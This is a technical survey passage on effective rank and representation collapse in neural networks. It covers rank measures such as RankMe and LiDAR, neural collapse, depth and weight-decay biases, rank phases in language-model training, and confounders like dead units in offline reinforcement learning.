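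RankMe probably works less because of the bound than because poor hyperparameters both lower the rank and make the features worse. If the bound were the main reason, low rank should have hurt accuracy less with a nonlinear classifier, because the bound does not apply to it. But Garrido and colleagues tried a three-layer network and a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the relation between rank and accuracy looked much the same. They describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. On the car images, the best VICReg model was not the one with the highest rank.

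### Noise can raise the rank

The main objection is that rank counts all variation, whether or not it is useful. Suppose a layer of 512 units has ten directions of variance 1 and no variation in the rest, so every soft rank is 10. Now add independent noise of variance 0.05 in all 512 directions. Ten directions then have variance 1.05 and 502 have variance 0.05, and the participation ratio is

(10 × 1.05 + 502 × 0.05)² / (10 × 1.05² + 502 × 0.05²) = 35.6² / 12.28 ≈ 103

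The features contain no new information about the input, yet the participation ratio has risen tenfold. The other measures rise too:

| Measure | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 10 | 34 |
| Participation ratio | 10 | 103 |
| Effective rank, squared | 10 | 290 |
| Effective rank, unsquared (RankMe) | 10 | 482 |

RankMe is the most sensitive because it does not square the singular values. It would score the noisy network much higher, even though a linear probe could do no better with that network's features.

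A trained encoder seldom adds random noise, but its features may vary with things that are irrelevant to later tasks, such as where the image was cropped. Some training methods reward such variation. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *LiDAR* that random outputs would satisfy both of VICReg's penalties against collapse. Garrido and colleagues had a related problem when they trained VICReg with 8,192 projector outputs on photographs of plants and animals. The measured rank rose above 2,048, although the encoder feeding the projector had only 2,048 outputs. A nonlinear projector can spread its input across more dimensions but cannot add information, so they capped the measured rank at 2,048.

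### LiDAR

Thilak and colleagues try to count only the variation that helps to tell images apart. They treat each image as its own class and make many views of it. They then compute two covariance matrices. The between-image matrix Σ_b describes how the average features of each image vary from image to image, and the within-image matrix Σ_w describes how views vary around their own image's average. LiDAR is the effective rank computed from the eigenvalues of

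Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2)

which compares the two kinds of variation in every direction. A small constant δ, added to the diagonal of Σ_w, keeps the inverse finite.

If the noise in the 512-unit example differs from view to view, Σ_w has variance 0.05 in every direction. Averaging over many views removes the noise from Σ_b, leaving only the ten directions of variance 1. The combined matrix then has ten eigenvalues of about 20 and the rest are zero, so LiDAR is still 10. With ten views per image, a tenth of the noise variance would remain after averaging and raise LiDAR to about 36. This is a good reason to use unbiased estimates of the two matrices, as Thilak and colleagues do. They also prove that appending independent noise to the features cannot raise LiDAR by more than a factor that approaches 1 as δ shrinks.

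LiDAR judges which variation is useful by the training task, not by the tasks the features are later used for. If the training views change an image's colours, LiDAR gives little weight to colour, even if someone later needs it to identify flowers. It also counts as useful a detail that is the same in every view of an image but has nothing to do with what the image shows.

Thilak and colleagues compared the measures using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that a measure ranks in the same order as probe accuracy minus the share it ranks in the opposite order. Their comparison included I-JEPA and data2vec, which are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) that predict the features of hidden parts of an input from the visible parts.

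| Models compared | RankMe | RankMe on altered images | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| I-JEPA, one hyperparameter varied at a time | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, all varied at random | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

For VICReg, RankMe ordered about 60% of pairs correctly and LiDAR about 90%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages RankMe, because Thilak and colleagues computed both measures on the encoder's features, while Garrido and colleagues designed RankMe for the projector's outputs. LiDAR did badly on VICReg's projector outputs, where its correlation with accuracy was sometimes negative. In the random search, computing RankMe on altered images gave the highest correlation.

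The I-JEPA results are the clearest evidence against choosing the model with the highest rank. The rank of I-JEPA's features rose early in training and then fell quickly, and accuracy peaked far from where rank was highest. When Thilak and colleagues varied one hyperparameter at a time, the best model reached 70.6% accuracy, the one selected using RankMe 56.8%, and the one selected using LiDAR 67.9%. RankMe's loss of 14 points is much larger than the average loss of 0.4 points in Garrido and colleagues' tests, so its success with VICReg, SimCLR and DINO does not extend to every kind of self-supervised training.

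### Rank as a collapse alarm in 2026

In 2026, researchers working on JEPAs often use effective rank to detect collapse. In *Drive vs. Decay*, De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) study when a network that starts near the collapsed state escapes it. In their linear model, each direction has a drive γ, which makes it grow, and a decay σ (not a singular value), which makes it shrink. A direction escapes if μ = γ/σ > 1, and the number that escape limits the rank of the features that emerge.

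Scaling the predictor, the part of the network that guesses the hidden features, changes μ. The predictor's weights enter the drive once and the decay twice, so dividing them all by 4 multiplies μ by 4. A direction with μ = 0.5, which would have died out, then has μ = 2 and grows. De Melo Costa and colleagues confirmed the predicted boundary between collapse and learning in more than 800 configurations trained on tables of data. They also designed a predictor that initially passes its input through almost unchanged. This predictor raised both the effective rank (unsquared) and accuracy on tables and images. However, it also changes the whole course of training, so the result does not establish that the higher rank caused the higher accuracy.

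Effective rank can be a late warning that training is failing. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, trained matching JEPAs on 100,000 images and 100,000 English sentences. A gap in a sentence often has several good completions, and a predictor trained on squared error learns to predict their average, which may not correspond to any of them. The encoder can make the task easier by giving the different completions similar features. In the text model, the features of the visible words first stopped gaining information about the hidden words, whose features became hard to predict. Training became unstable and the effective rank of the covariance matrix degenerated only later. The same pattern appeared with five different samples of sentences. The image model's effective rank did not degenerate.

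The alarm can also fail completely. In *SADL*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied LeWorldModel, a JEPA that predicts how an agent's actions will change a scene, and found that nearly all of the encoder's output was a component shared by every input. The projector subtracts each batch's average, so a loss computed on the projector's output has no effect on this component. Their method, SADL, penalizes the encoder's features when they vary too little to support the variety required of the projector's outputs.

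| LeWorldModel on four control tasks | Effective rank | Share of the features that differs between inputs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.2 | 0.01% | 21.5% |
| No regulariser | 69.4 | below 0.0001% | 24.1% |
| Regulariser after the projector | 14.5 | 3.3% | 31.9% |
| The same regulariser with SADL | 52.7 | 98.6% | 65.0% |

The ten networks without a regulariser had the highest effective rank, even though all of them had collapsed. Effective rank ignores scale, so once the real variation has vanished, it measures rounding errors, which are spread fairly evenly across directions. A useful warning of collapse therefore needs a second measure, such as the share of the features that differs between inputs.

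SADL raised both the rank and the success rate, but the higher rank may not explain the higher success rate. After one epoch (a full pass through the training data) without SADL, INTACT, a related model that picks actions without a search, had a success rate of 40.5% and an effective rank of 17. With SADL, it had a success rate of 82.6% and a rank of 29 after a quarter of an epoch. The share of the features that differed between inputs had by then reached 96%, compared with 3% without SADL. By the end of the epoch, the rank had risen to 52, but the success rate had risen only to 94.9%. Most of the improvement came before most of the rise in rank, and removing the component shared between inputs could explain that improvement.

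Pushing harder for varied features can also do harm. Sun, Feng and colleagues tested another penalty, which constantly pushes features to spread out. In 5 of 24 runs, at least half of the encoder's output differed between inputs, but the agent succeeded less than 30% of the time.

### Low rank without failure, and useful unevenness

Giakoumoglou and colleagues separate three failures that are often called "collapse": a constant encoder that reaches zero loss, features with a low effective rank, and features on which a linear probe does badly. They report that these can occur independently, so a fall in rank need not mean that the network fails at its task. In one of their examples, a small image model trained with a contrastive loss and no separate regulariser reached a probe accuracy of 51.6%, only 3.4 percentage points below the version with a regulariser. Class-driven compression in networks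 trained with labels is a stronger example of low rank without failure.

A regulariser can also make the spectrum too even. LeWorldModel plans by choosing the actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal in feature space, and its usual regulariser pushes the features towards equal variance in every direction. Kang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models*, show what this does to distances. If a linear encoder A gives the features equal variance, and the states of the environment have covariance Σ, then

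|A(x − g)|² = s · (x − g)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − g)

where x is a state, g is the goal and s is a constant. Errors count for more in directions where the training data varied less. Suppose an agent's horizontal position had a variance of 100 in training and its vertical position a variance of 1. Being 5 units off horizontally then costs 25/100 = 0.25, while being 1 unit off vertically costs 1. The planner would choose to end up 5 units from the goal when it could have been 1 unit away, even if all its predictions were perfect.

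Kang and colleagues let training choose how to share out the variance, with the total fixed and the largest target variance at most twice the smallest. Planning improved in all four environments:

| Environment | Equal target variances | Learned target variances |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 87% | 93% |
| Reacher | 86% | 89% |
| PushT | 96% | 97% |
| Cube | 74% | 79% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs with 50 pairs of starting points and goals, so the difference in PushT is one or two attempts. More unevenness did not consistently improve success. In single runs, raising the limit from 2 to 16 increased success from 90% to 94% in TwoRoom but reduced it from 98% to 92% in PushT.

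The planner did better because distances in feature space more closely matched distances in the task, and a count of directions does not measure that match. The experiment does not favour low rank as such, since with a limit of 2 the target variances still have an effective rank above 180 out of a possible 192. The effective rank of the features themselves, computed from covariance eigenvalues, ranged from 74 to 111 across the reported runs.

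## The case that low rank is a normal result of good training

A network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of object only has to tell those ten kinds apart. The background, lighting and camera angle are irrelevant to the answer, and features that record them give the final layer more ways to fit chance patterns in the training set. On this view, a network that has learned what matters should discard the rest, and a falling rank means that training is working. The best example is neural collapse, where the task determines the rank exactly because all the training images of a class end up at nearly the same point.

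### The rank of a collapsed classifier

Suppose a training set has n images in C equally common classes, and the members of each class have merged completely. After centring, the feature matrix has n/C identical rows for each class, which hold that class's average minus the overall average. Neural collapse gives these C vectors equal lengths and equal angles, so the table of their dot products is

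a(I − J/C)

where a is a constant, I is the identity matrix and J is a C × C table of ones. Multiplying a vector by I − J/C subtracts the vector's average from each of its entries. A vector whose entries sum to zero therefore stays the same, and a constant vector becomes zero. There are C − 1 independent vectors whose entries sum to zero, so the table has C − 1 eigenvalues equal to a and one equal to 0. Repeating each row n/C times multiplies them all by n/C, which leaves the feature matrix with C − 1 equal singular values and no others.

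The stable rank, the participation ratio and both versions of effective rank then all equal C − 1. With ten classes, each is 9 out of a possible 512 in a 512-unit layer, at 100% training accuracy. The 99% rank is also 9, but it falls slightly below C − 1 when there are more than 100 classes.

Real training only approaches this state, and the measures approach 9 at very different speeds. Suppose the features still vary a little within each class, in all 512 directions, with a standard deviation 1% as large as the variation between classes in each of its nine directions:

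| Measure | Complete collapse | 1% variation within classes |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 9 | 9.05 |
| Participation ratio | 9 | 9.10 |
| Effective rank, squared | 9 | 9.5 |
| Effective rank, unsquared | 9 | 73 |
| 99% rank | 9 | 498 |

A network can thus be very close to neural collapse while its 99% rank is still close to the width of the layer.

### What the network loses if the labels change

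Once the members of a class have merged, a readout must give them all the same output. The best it can do with a new target is to predict the target's average within each old class, so the share of the target that it cannot fit is

(variance within the old classes) / (total variance)

If the new task is to separate animals from vehicles, this share is zero, because each old class contains only animals or only vehicles. If the task is to separate day from night, and half the pictures in every class show night, the share is 100% and the readout does no better than chance. If half the classes are 90% daytime pictures and the other half are 10%, the readout gets 90% of the pictures right and leaves 36% of the variance unfitted.

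The earlier layers may still hold information that the last layer has discarded. Two pictures of ships that have merged in the last layer usually differ in the layers below, and they can have different errors under the new labels. The gradient for an earlier layer multiplies each picture's error signal by that picture's activations, so training can separate the two again unless the units have frozen or the lower layers have merged the pictures as well.

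Long training may still make features less useful on other data. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, prove that when a two-layer network starts from small weights, its features cluster around a few directions early in training, however wide the hidden layer is. For one family of datasets, they show that the bias toward simple features strengthens later in training. They suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to data unlike the training set, and their image experiments support this.

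### Depth favours low rank

Low rank also appears when there are no classes to merge. *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2021) conjectures that adding layers increases the proportion of weight settings that give low-rank features. The simplest case is a deep linear network, whose layers multiply together. If every layer made one direction half as strong as another, the stronger direction would be twice as strong after one layer and more than 65,000 times as strong after 16.

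They drew 4,096 random settings of the weights for networks of 1 to 16 layers and measured the features on 256 random inputs. Deeper networks tended to have a lower effective rank before any training, with or without ReLUs. (Their "effective rank" is the entropy without the exponential, computed from the similarities between inputs, which has the effect of squaring the singular values. A value of 2 on their scale means about 7.4 directions.)

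After training, deeper networks still had lower-rank features than shallower ones, although all of them reached zero error on the same regression problems. In linear networks, this pattern held for five optimisers, including an evolutionary search that uses no gradients. It also held when shallow networks started from weights with the low rank typical of a 32-layer network.

Huh and colleagues tested whether this preference helps by replacing linear layers in image classifiers with products of several linear layers. The new networks can compute the same functions as the old ones, so any difference in accuracy must come from how they train.

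| Network | Images | Original accuracy | With extra linear layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers | CIFAR-10 | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Six layers | CIFAR-100 | 57.0% | 63.5% |
| AlexNet, 8 layers | ImageNet | 57.3% | 59.1% |
| ResNet10 | ImageNet | 62.8% | 63.7% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 67.3% | 67.7% |

The benefit of the extra linear layers shrank as the original network got deeper, and they made a 34-layer network worse. The features of the modified six-layer network had a lower rank, but this may not be why it was more accurate. When Huh and colleagues penalised effective rank directly, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose only from 57.0% to 57.2%, while a penalty on stable rank raised it to 58.3%. Extra linear layers also change the course of gradient descent in ways that a penalty does not.

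The same preference for low rank hurts performance when the task needs many directions. On linear regression problems, shallow ReLU networks fitted targets of every rank from 1 to 64, while deeper networks had more error as the target's rank rose. Huh and colleagues tried a wide range of optimiser settings and none fixed this, though they accept that a better optimiser might.

### Weight decay and merged classes

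Another pressure towards low rank comes from weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights. Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues, in *Neural Rank Collapse*, prove a theorem that connects it to neural collapse. Let W be the weights of one layer, G the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to W, and λ the strength of the penalty. When training has settled, the loss and the penalty pull equally hard in opposite directions:

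G + 2λW = 0, so W = −G/(2λ)

The weight matrix is then a multiple of the gradient and has the same rank. The gradient from a single example is a column of error signals multiplied by a row of activations from the layer below, so its rank is at most 1. Examples with the same activations and the same label contribute the same matrix. If there are C classes and all the examples in each class have the same activations in some layer, each later weight matrix has rank at most C, however wide the layers are.

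If the classes have only partly merged, G is a matrix of rank at most C plus a remainder. The remainder is at most MV, where V is the average squared distance of the examples from their class averages and M measures how sharply the gradient curves as the activations change. V is a squared distance because the first-order errors cancel, since deviations from an average sum to zero. Dividing by 2λ, W is within

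MV / (2λ)

of a matrix of rank at most C. If M stays the same, doubling the weight decay halves this distance, and halving the spread within classes cuts it to a quarter.

The theorem describes weight matrices, and an activation function can raise the rank of the features that a low-rank layer produces. The theorem also applies only once training has settled, which may never happen in an agent whose targets keep changing.

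### Low rank as a sign of feature learning

If learning useful features lowers the rank, a rank measure might reveal whether a network is learning features at all. Theorists call training "rich" if it transforms the features to suit the task, and "lazy" if the features barely change and the network behaves much like a linear model on top of them. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, propose a score between 0 (richest) and 1. It compares the features before the final layer with the outputs after it, using a standard index of similarity called centred kernel alignment. For centred features, their definition works out as

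D = 1 − f √(PR / r)

where PR is the participation ratio of the features, r is the number of independent directions in the centred outputs, and f is the share of the features' variance that one could predict linearly from the outputs.

In a fully collapsed ten-class network, f is 1 and both PR and r are 9, so D is 0. If the features varied equally in all 512 directions, f would be 9/512 and D would be 0.87. D also rises if the rank is too low. If a single direction held almost all the variance, PR would be about 1 and D would be at least 0.67. D is therefore lowest when the rank matches the outputs, so it fits the compression view better than a count of directions does.

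Nam and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a network trained with very strong weight decay, which learned almost nothing. Its accuracy on handwritten digits stayed at about 10%, no better than guessing. A standard measure of neural collapse fell almost to zero, as if the classes had separated perfectly, but D rose from 0.59 to 1.0.

In ordinary training, a lower D often went with better accuracy on new data. Every network in this table had fitted its training set perfectly:

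| Network and task | Condition | Test accuracy | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, modular arithmetic | step 200 | 5.2% | 0.51 |
| Transformer, modular arithmetic | step 3,000 | 99.8% | 0.11 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | no weight decay | 93.5% | 0.05 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | weight decay 0.001 | 94.8% | 0.003 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | learning rate 0.005 | 66.3% | 0.053 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | learning rate 0.05 | 78.3% | 0.025 |
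| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | learning rate 0.2 | 74.5% | 0.039 |

The transformer is a case of grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples.

Rich training can also discard useful information. Nam and colleagues wrote a label into the first ten pixels of each image of a digit, using the correct label for training images and a random one for test images. When they trained all the layers of a four-layer network, it concentrated its features on ten directions. It relied on the written labels, which predicted the training labels, instead of the digit's shape, and did badly on the test. When they trained only the last layer, the network used the whole image and did better.

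### Stable rank inside language models

Neural collapse gives no reason to expect a low rank in language models. A language model predicts the next token, so its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and there are usually far more of them than units in a layer. With 50,000 tokens, the collapsed arrangement would need 49,999 directions, but a layer of 4,096 units has at most 4,096.

The December 2025 paper *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* tracks the stable rank during the training of a version of NanoGPT, a small language model. The stable rank stayed low in every block throughout training, although the activations in the feed-forward modules could have had a rank of up to 3,072.

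This affects which optimiser works best. Spectral optimisers such as Muon keep the directions of a weight matrix's gradient but make its singular values equal, so weak directions get as large an update as strong ones. To compare them with gradient descent, let g_i be the singular values of the gradient and σ_i those of the activations entering the layer. Gradient descent must keep its steps small enough to be safe even if the whole update acts along the strongest direction of the activations, so the improvement it can guarantee in one step is proportional to

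Σg_i² / σ1²

A spectral update has the same size in every direction, so its effect on the outputs depends on the total strength of the activations, and its guaranteed improvement is proportional to

(Σg_i)² / Σσ_i²

Dividing the second expression by the first gives

[(Σg_i)² / Σg_i²] / (stable rank of the activations)

The term in square brackets is the gradient's "nuclear rank", which is high when the gradient's singular values are similar. With a nuclear rank of 100 and a stable rank of 3, the spectral step guarantees about 33 times as much improvement. These guarantees are lower bounds for a single step, so the actual advantage may be much smaller.

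The low stable rank in NanoGPT is weak evidence that the model has learned what matters, because the average activation keeps the stable rank of uncentred features low even in randomly initialised networks. SwiGLU, an activation function that multiplies two signals together, gives an average close to zero in a random layer, so the stable rank grows in proportion to the layer's width. In the paper's test with such features, gradient descent performed better than the spectral method.

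Low stable rank may be harmful even though it is normal. Spectral updates help because ordinary gradient descent learns slowly along weak directions. This slow learning is also part of the argument that low rank means lost capacity.

### Rank phases in language-model training

Effective rank both rises and falls as a language model trains. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured it in open models from the OLMo-2 and Pythia families, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They took the last layer's activations at the final token of each of 15,000 passages of web text and computed effective rank from the covariance eigenvalues, which correspond to squared singular values.

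The rank collapsed quickly at the start of training, while the learning rate was still increasing, and early checkpoints produced repetitive text. The rank then grew two- to threefold before falling again. The largest OLMo-2 model tracked showed signs of further rises and falls late in training.

Li and colleagues compared these phases with what the Pythia models were learning. As the rank rose, the models' predictions grew closer to those of a simple program that looks up the longest matching phrase in the training data, usually four tokens or fewer. The resemblance peaked near the end of the rise. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, came while the rank was falling. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved in both phases.

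The fall looks like compression, but the models had not stopped using their weaker directions. Li and colleagues removed the strongest directions from the features of trained models, or removed everything else, and measured accuracy on SciQ, where guessing gives 25%:

| Model | All directions | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
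| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

The ten strongest directions were almost irrelevant to the models' answers, but the models needed many of the weaker ones. A low effective rank therefore means that the variance is concentrated in a few directions, though the information may be in others.

Li and colleagues used a small linear model to suggest why the rank might fall without the network discarding anything. The model's features have fewer dimensions than there are classes, and some classes are much more common than others, just as some words are. Training separates the common classes first, which spreads the features out. The rare classes then have to share the existing directions, and the strongest direction grows fastest, so the effective rank falls. It did not fall when the researchers made the classes equally common or gave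 the model enough dimensions.

Later training can raise or lower the rank. In an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu family, the rank rose while the model learned from example answers, and rose again while it learned which of two answers people preferred. The rank fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256.

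This can happen when a model becomes reliable at some problems and stops solving others. A model that solves half the problems easily and never solves the rest scores about 50% with either 16 or 256 attempts. A model with a 1% chance on every problem scores 15% with 16 attempts and 92% with 256. The fall in rank therefore coincided with better performance in few attempts and a narrower range of solutions, although Li and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational.

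A higher rank was not always better. Li and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints of a small OLMo-2 model on one set of conversations and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on a second set that was closer to the test. The checkpoints' rank rose with longer pretraining, but the share of comparisons won by the models fine-tuned on the first set fell from 14% to 9%.

### Telling compression from damage

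Low rank can be efficient for the current task but harmful for the next. In Lyle and colleagues' model of an agent without rewards, a rank of zero is perfectly efficient because the agent only has to predict zero. When the first reward arrives, the final layer has no features it can use to predict anything else.

Compression should stop at the number of directions the task needs, but damage can go further. The collapsed actor in Moalla and colleagues' study had the same features in every state of a game that required different actions, so it had lost directions it needed. The evidence from Dohare and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment is less clear. As the number of classes grew from 5 to 100, a network that compressed each class to a single point would have gone from using 4 directions to using 99, but the 99% rank fell. The rank could still fall during this kind of compression if the network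 started with many weak directions. If the rank ended well below 99, compression would be a poor explanation.

A direct test would start with two copies of a ten-class network that has just fitted its training set. One copy would stop there, and the other would continue training until the features within each class had merged. Both copies and a freshly initialised network would then train all their layers on new labels that cut across the old classes. If low rank itself impairs learning, the merged copy should learn more slowly than the other copy. If low rank is only compression, the two copies should learn about equally fast once the earlier layers have rebuilt the missing features. The extra training would also change the size of the weights and the number of dead units, so the experiment would have to match the copies on both.

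## The case that rank is a confounded symptom

Dead units and large weights would complicate such an experiment because either can lower a network's rank and slow its learning. A factor that affects two quantities in this way, called a confounder, can make them rise and fall together even if neither affects the other.

In *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) examined whether confounders explain the link between rank and performance in agents that learn from recorded experience. Kumar and colleagues had found that such agents tend to play worse as their rank falls, but had not claimed that low rank is the cause. Gulcehre and colleagues call the causal claim the "rank collapse hypothesis" and looked for counterexamples to it in bsuite, a collection of small test problems; Atari games; and a level of DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional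 world in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings and needs a memory. Their "effective rank" is the 99% rank of the last hidden layer, measured on 512 inputs.

### A correlation that depends on the sweep

A hyperparameter sweep trains many versions of an agent with different settings. In a narrow sweep by Gulcehre and colleagues, which used one algorithm, batches of 32 examples and a few learning rates, agents with a higher rank tended to score better on Atari games. When the researchers added other models and many more settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents in this broad sweep had a collapsed rank but matched the best scores from the narrow sweep, while others had a high rank and played badly. A broad sweep on DeepMind Lab also showed no strong correlation.

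New settings can remove a correlation between rank and score if they change the rank without improving the score. Suppose two agents have ranks of 20 and 150 and scores of 10 and 100, which is a perfect correlation. Adding two agents that each have a rank of 200 and a score of 10 reduces the correlation to 0.06.

Gulcehre and colleagues' causal diagram includes two kinds of confounder that can affect both the rank and the score. Some are choices researchers make before training, such as the task, the architecture, the learning rate and the number of training steps. Others are hidden factors that change during training, such as the number of dead units and the size of the weights.

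Researchers cannot simply set a network's rank to a chosen value. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore varied the training choices on two Atari games, Asterix and Gravitar, and measured the average effect on the rank at the end of training:

| Change | Effect on final 99% rank |
|---|---|
| tanh units instead of ReLUs | +67.0 ± 7.1 |
| Learning rate of 0.00003 instead of 0.0003 | −54.2 ± 7.5 |
| New copy of the network for computing targets every 200 steps instead of every 2,500 | −15.2 ± 8.2 |
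| Training that favours flat regions of the loss | −10.1 ± 8.3 |
| Gravitar instead of Asterix | −9.4 ± 8.3 |
| Small extra contrastive loss | +8.1 ± 8.3 |
| 5% of the data instead of all of it | +5.1 ± 8.3 |

The activation function and the learning rate had by far the largest effects on rank. If one agent's rank is 60 higher than another's, the reason may just be that the first agent uses tanh.

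### ReLU and tanh

For the same two games, Gulcehre and colleagues compared the scores of agents above and below various rank thresholds, using 256 combinations of settings. Rewards are frequent in Asterix and rare in Gravitar. With the threshold at the median rank, the high-rank agents had this advantage in normalised score:

| Game | ReLU agents | tanh agents | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
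| Asterix | 0.089 ± 0.025 | 0.009 ± 0.005 | 0.007 ± 0.013 |
| Gravitar | 1.146 ± 0.163 | 0.185 ± 0.118 | 0.569 ± 0.098 |

The advantage was statistically significant at all eight thresholds tested (four per game) for ReLU agents, but at only three for tanh agents. In Gravitar, it was between 1.1 and 1.7 for ReLU and never above 0.25 for tanh.

They call these differences "average treatment effects", but they sorted finished runs by rank instead of changing rank experimentally. They acknowledge that hidden factors may produce the differences. For example, ReLU agents with a low rank also tend to have many dead units.

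Combining groups can also hide a real effect (Simpson's paradox). If a higher rank helped ReLU and tanh agents equally, but tanh also raised every agent's rank without improving its score, the benefit could disappear in the combined data. Gulcehre and colleagues checked for this by splitting the data into subgroups and found no consistent trend that disappeared in the combined data. The relation between rank and score does seem to differ between the two activation functions.

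The activation function also affected whether the rank collapsed. On DeepMind Lab, a recurrent network (one with a memory) that used tanh kept its rank throughout training. When Gulcehre and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU in the memory cells, the rank fell to a very small value. It also fell when they replaced the whole recurrent part with ordinary ReLU layers.

### Three phases of offline Q-learning

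Offline Q-learning trains a network by bootstrapping from recorded experience. In ReLU agents trained this way, Gulcehre and colleagues identify three phases:

| Phase | 99% rank | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Simple behaviours | falls abruptly, sometimes below 10, then slowly rises | low scores |
| Complex behaviours | rises further, then usually levels off | high scores |
| Underfitting | falls again, often to 1 | scores often collapse |

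The early fall in rank takes only a handful of updates and does not hurt performance. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that gradient descent first learns simple functions, which don't depend on most of the variation in the game, but they write that the cause and role of the fall remain unknown. Few units are dead at this point, so training can still change most of the features.

The late fall has a clearer cause, since by then many ReLUs are dead. A layer with D units, of which η are dead, has a rank of at most

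D − η

If 500 of a layer's 512 units are dead, its rank cannot exceed 12. Dead units also stop learning, so two 512-unit layers that both have a rank of 5 could respond very differently to further training. Training can make the outputs more varied in a layer whose units are all active, but in a layer with 507 dead units it can adjust only the other five, unless changes in earlier layers revive some of the dead ones.

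Large learning rates and small batches killed more units and lowered the rank. At the end of training, the number of dead units strongly predicted the rank. Dead units are therefore a likely confounder, because they lower the rank directly by always outputting zero and can also stop the agent from learning. But agents played badly only when the rank was extremely low, so losing some units did little harm.

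When Gulcehre and colleagues tried 12 learning rates, the rank was highest at intermediate ones. Agents with low learning rates were still in the phase of simple behaviours, and those with high learning rates had already reached the underfitting phase. As training continued from 1 million to 20 million steps, the peak moved towards lower learning rates. A low rank at a single checkpoint can therefore mean that an agent has barely started to learn or that it has already failed. The rank at earlier checkpoints and the number of dead units help to distinguish these cases.

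The data also affect which phases an agent goes through. At the same learning rate, an agent went through all three phases in the game MsPacman but never left the first in IceHockey. The expert that recorded the IceHockey data played badly, so most of the data came from random exploration.

Gulcehre and colleagues think the late collapse comes mainly from errors in the estimated values of actions missing from the data. Bootstrapping can spread these errors to other values. In agents trained for 20 million steps, larger value errors went with lower rank in most games. Agents that learned to imitate the recorded actions, without bootstrapping, also had dead units, a collapsed rank and poor scores when the learning rate was high enough, though Q-learning agents collapsed at lower learning rates.

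### When rank and performance move apart

In several of Gulcehre and colleagues' Atari comparisons, the group with the higher rank played worse:

| Comparison | Higher rank | Better scores |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning or imitation | imitation | Q-learning |
| Adam or RMSProp (two optimisers) | RMSProp | Adam |
| Strong contrastive loss or none | contrastive loss | none |

The comparison with imitation is the weakest evidence, because an agent that copies recorded play cannot do much better than the player it copies, whatever its rank. But the comparison can also be used to check whether a high rank makes agents more robust. Gulcehre and colleagues shifted or rescaled the game images and measured what fraction of its original score each agent kept. Across six games, the Q-learning agents had a lower rank than the imitation agents but kept a larger fraction of their scores.

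Another experiment trained pairs of agents with the same kind of updates on identical batches of data. The two agents in each pair started from different weights, and only one, the active agent, played the game and produced the data. The other, the passive agent, usually ended with a lower rank and a much worse score. Gulcehre and colleagues judge the gap in scores too large for the difference in rank to explain.

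In a variant, the passive agent began as an exact copy of a partly trained active agent, which then stopped learning but kept playing to supply data. A falling rank cannot explain why the copy's score declined. When the copy used Q-learning, its rank stayed level while its score collapsed. When it learned from Monte Carlo returns, its rank rose and its score still fell, though less steeply in most games.

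Varying the amount of data gave mixed results. With only 5% of the recorded experience, both rank and score collapsed in the games plotted, although the table of training choices above shows no clear effect of this change on final rank. An agent with half the data sometimes had a higher rank than one with all of it but played worse. In Zaxxon, the agent with all the data finished with the lower score, although its rank was at least as high.

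### Does the correlation keep its direction?

Gulcehre and colleagues mostly compared rank with scores. Lyle and colleagues (2023) compared rank with plasticity, which they measured by training copies of each agent on new random targets. They reasoned that a cause of plasticity should correlate with it in the same direction in every setting, so they ruled out any quantity whose correlation changed direction from one task to another.

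For this test, they turned image classification into a game in which the agent sees a picture and chooses one of ten actions. In one version, it earns a reward for naming the right class. In another, the labels are random and it has to memorise them. In a third, a correct answer brings up a picture from the next class, and only a correct answer on the last class earns a reward. Each version used either CIFAR-10 photographs or handwritten digits. They trained 128 agents with various optimisers and random seeds.

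Lyle and colleagues tested feature rank, the share of inactive units, the size of the weights and the rank of the weight matrices, and found that none correlated consistently with loss of plasticity. For feature rank and inactive units, the direction of the correlation depended on how the game gave rewards. For the two weight measures, it depended on the images. For example, larger weights went with greater loss of plasticity on the photographs but slightly less on the digits. In many versions of the game, there was no correlation.

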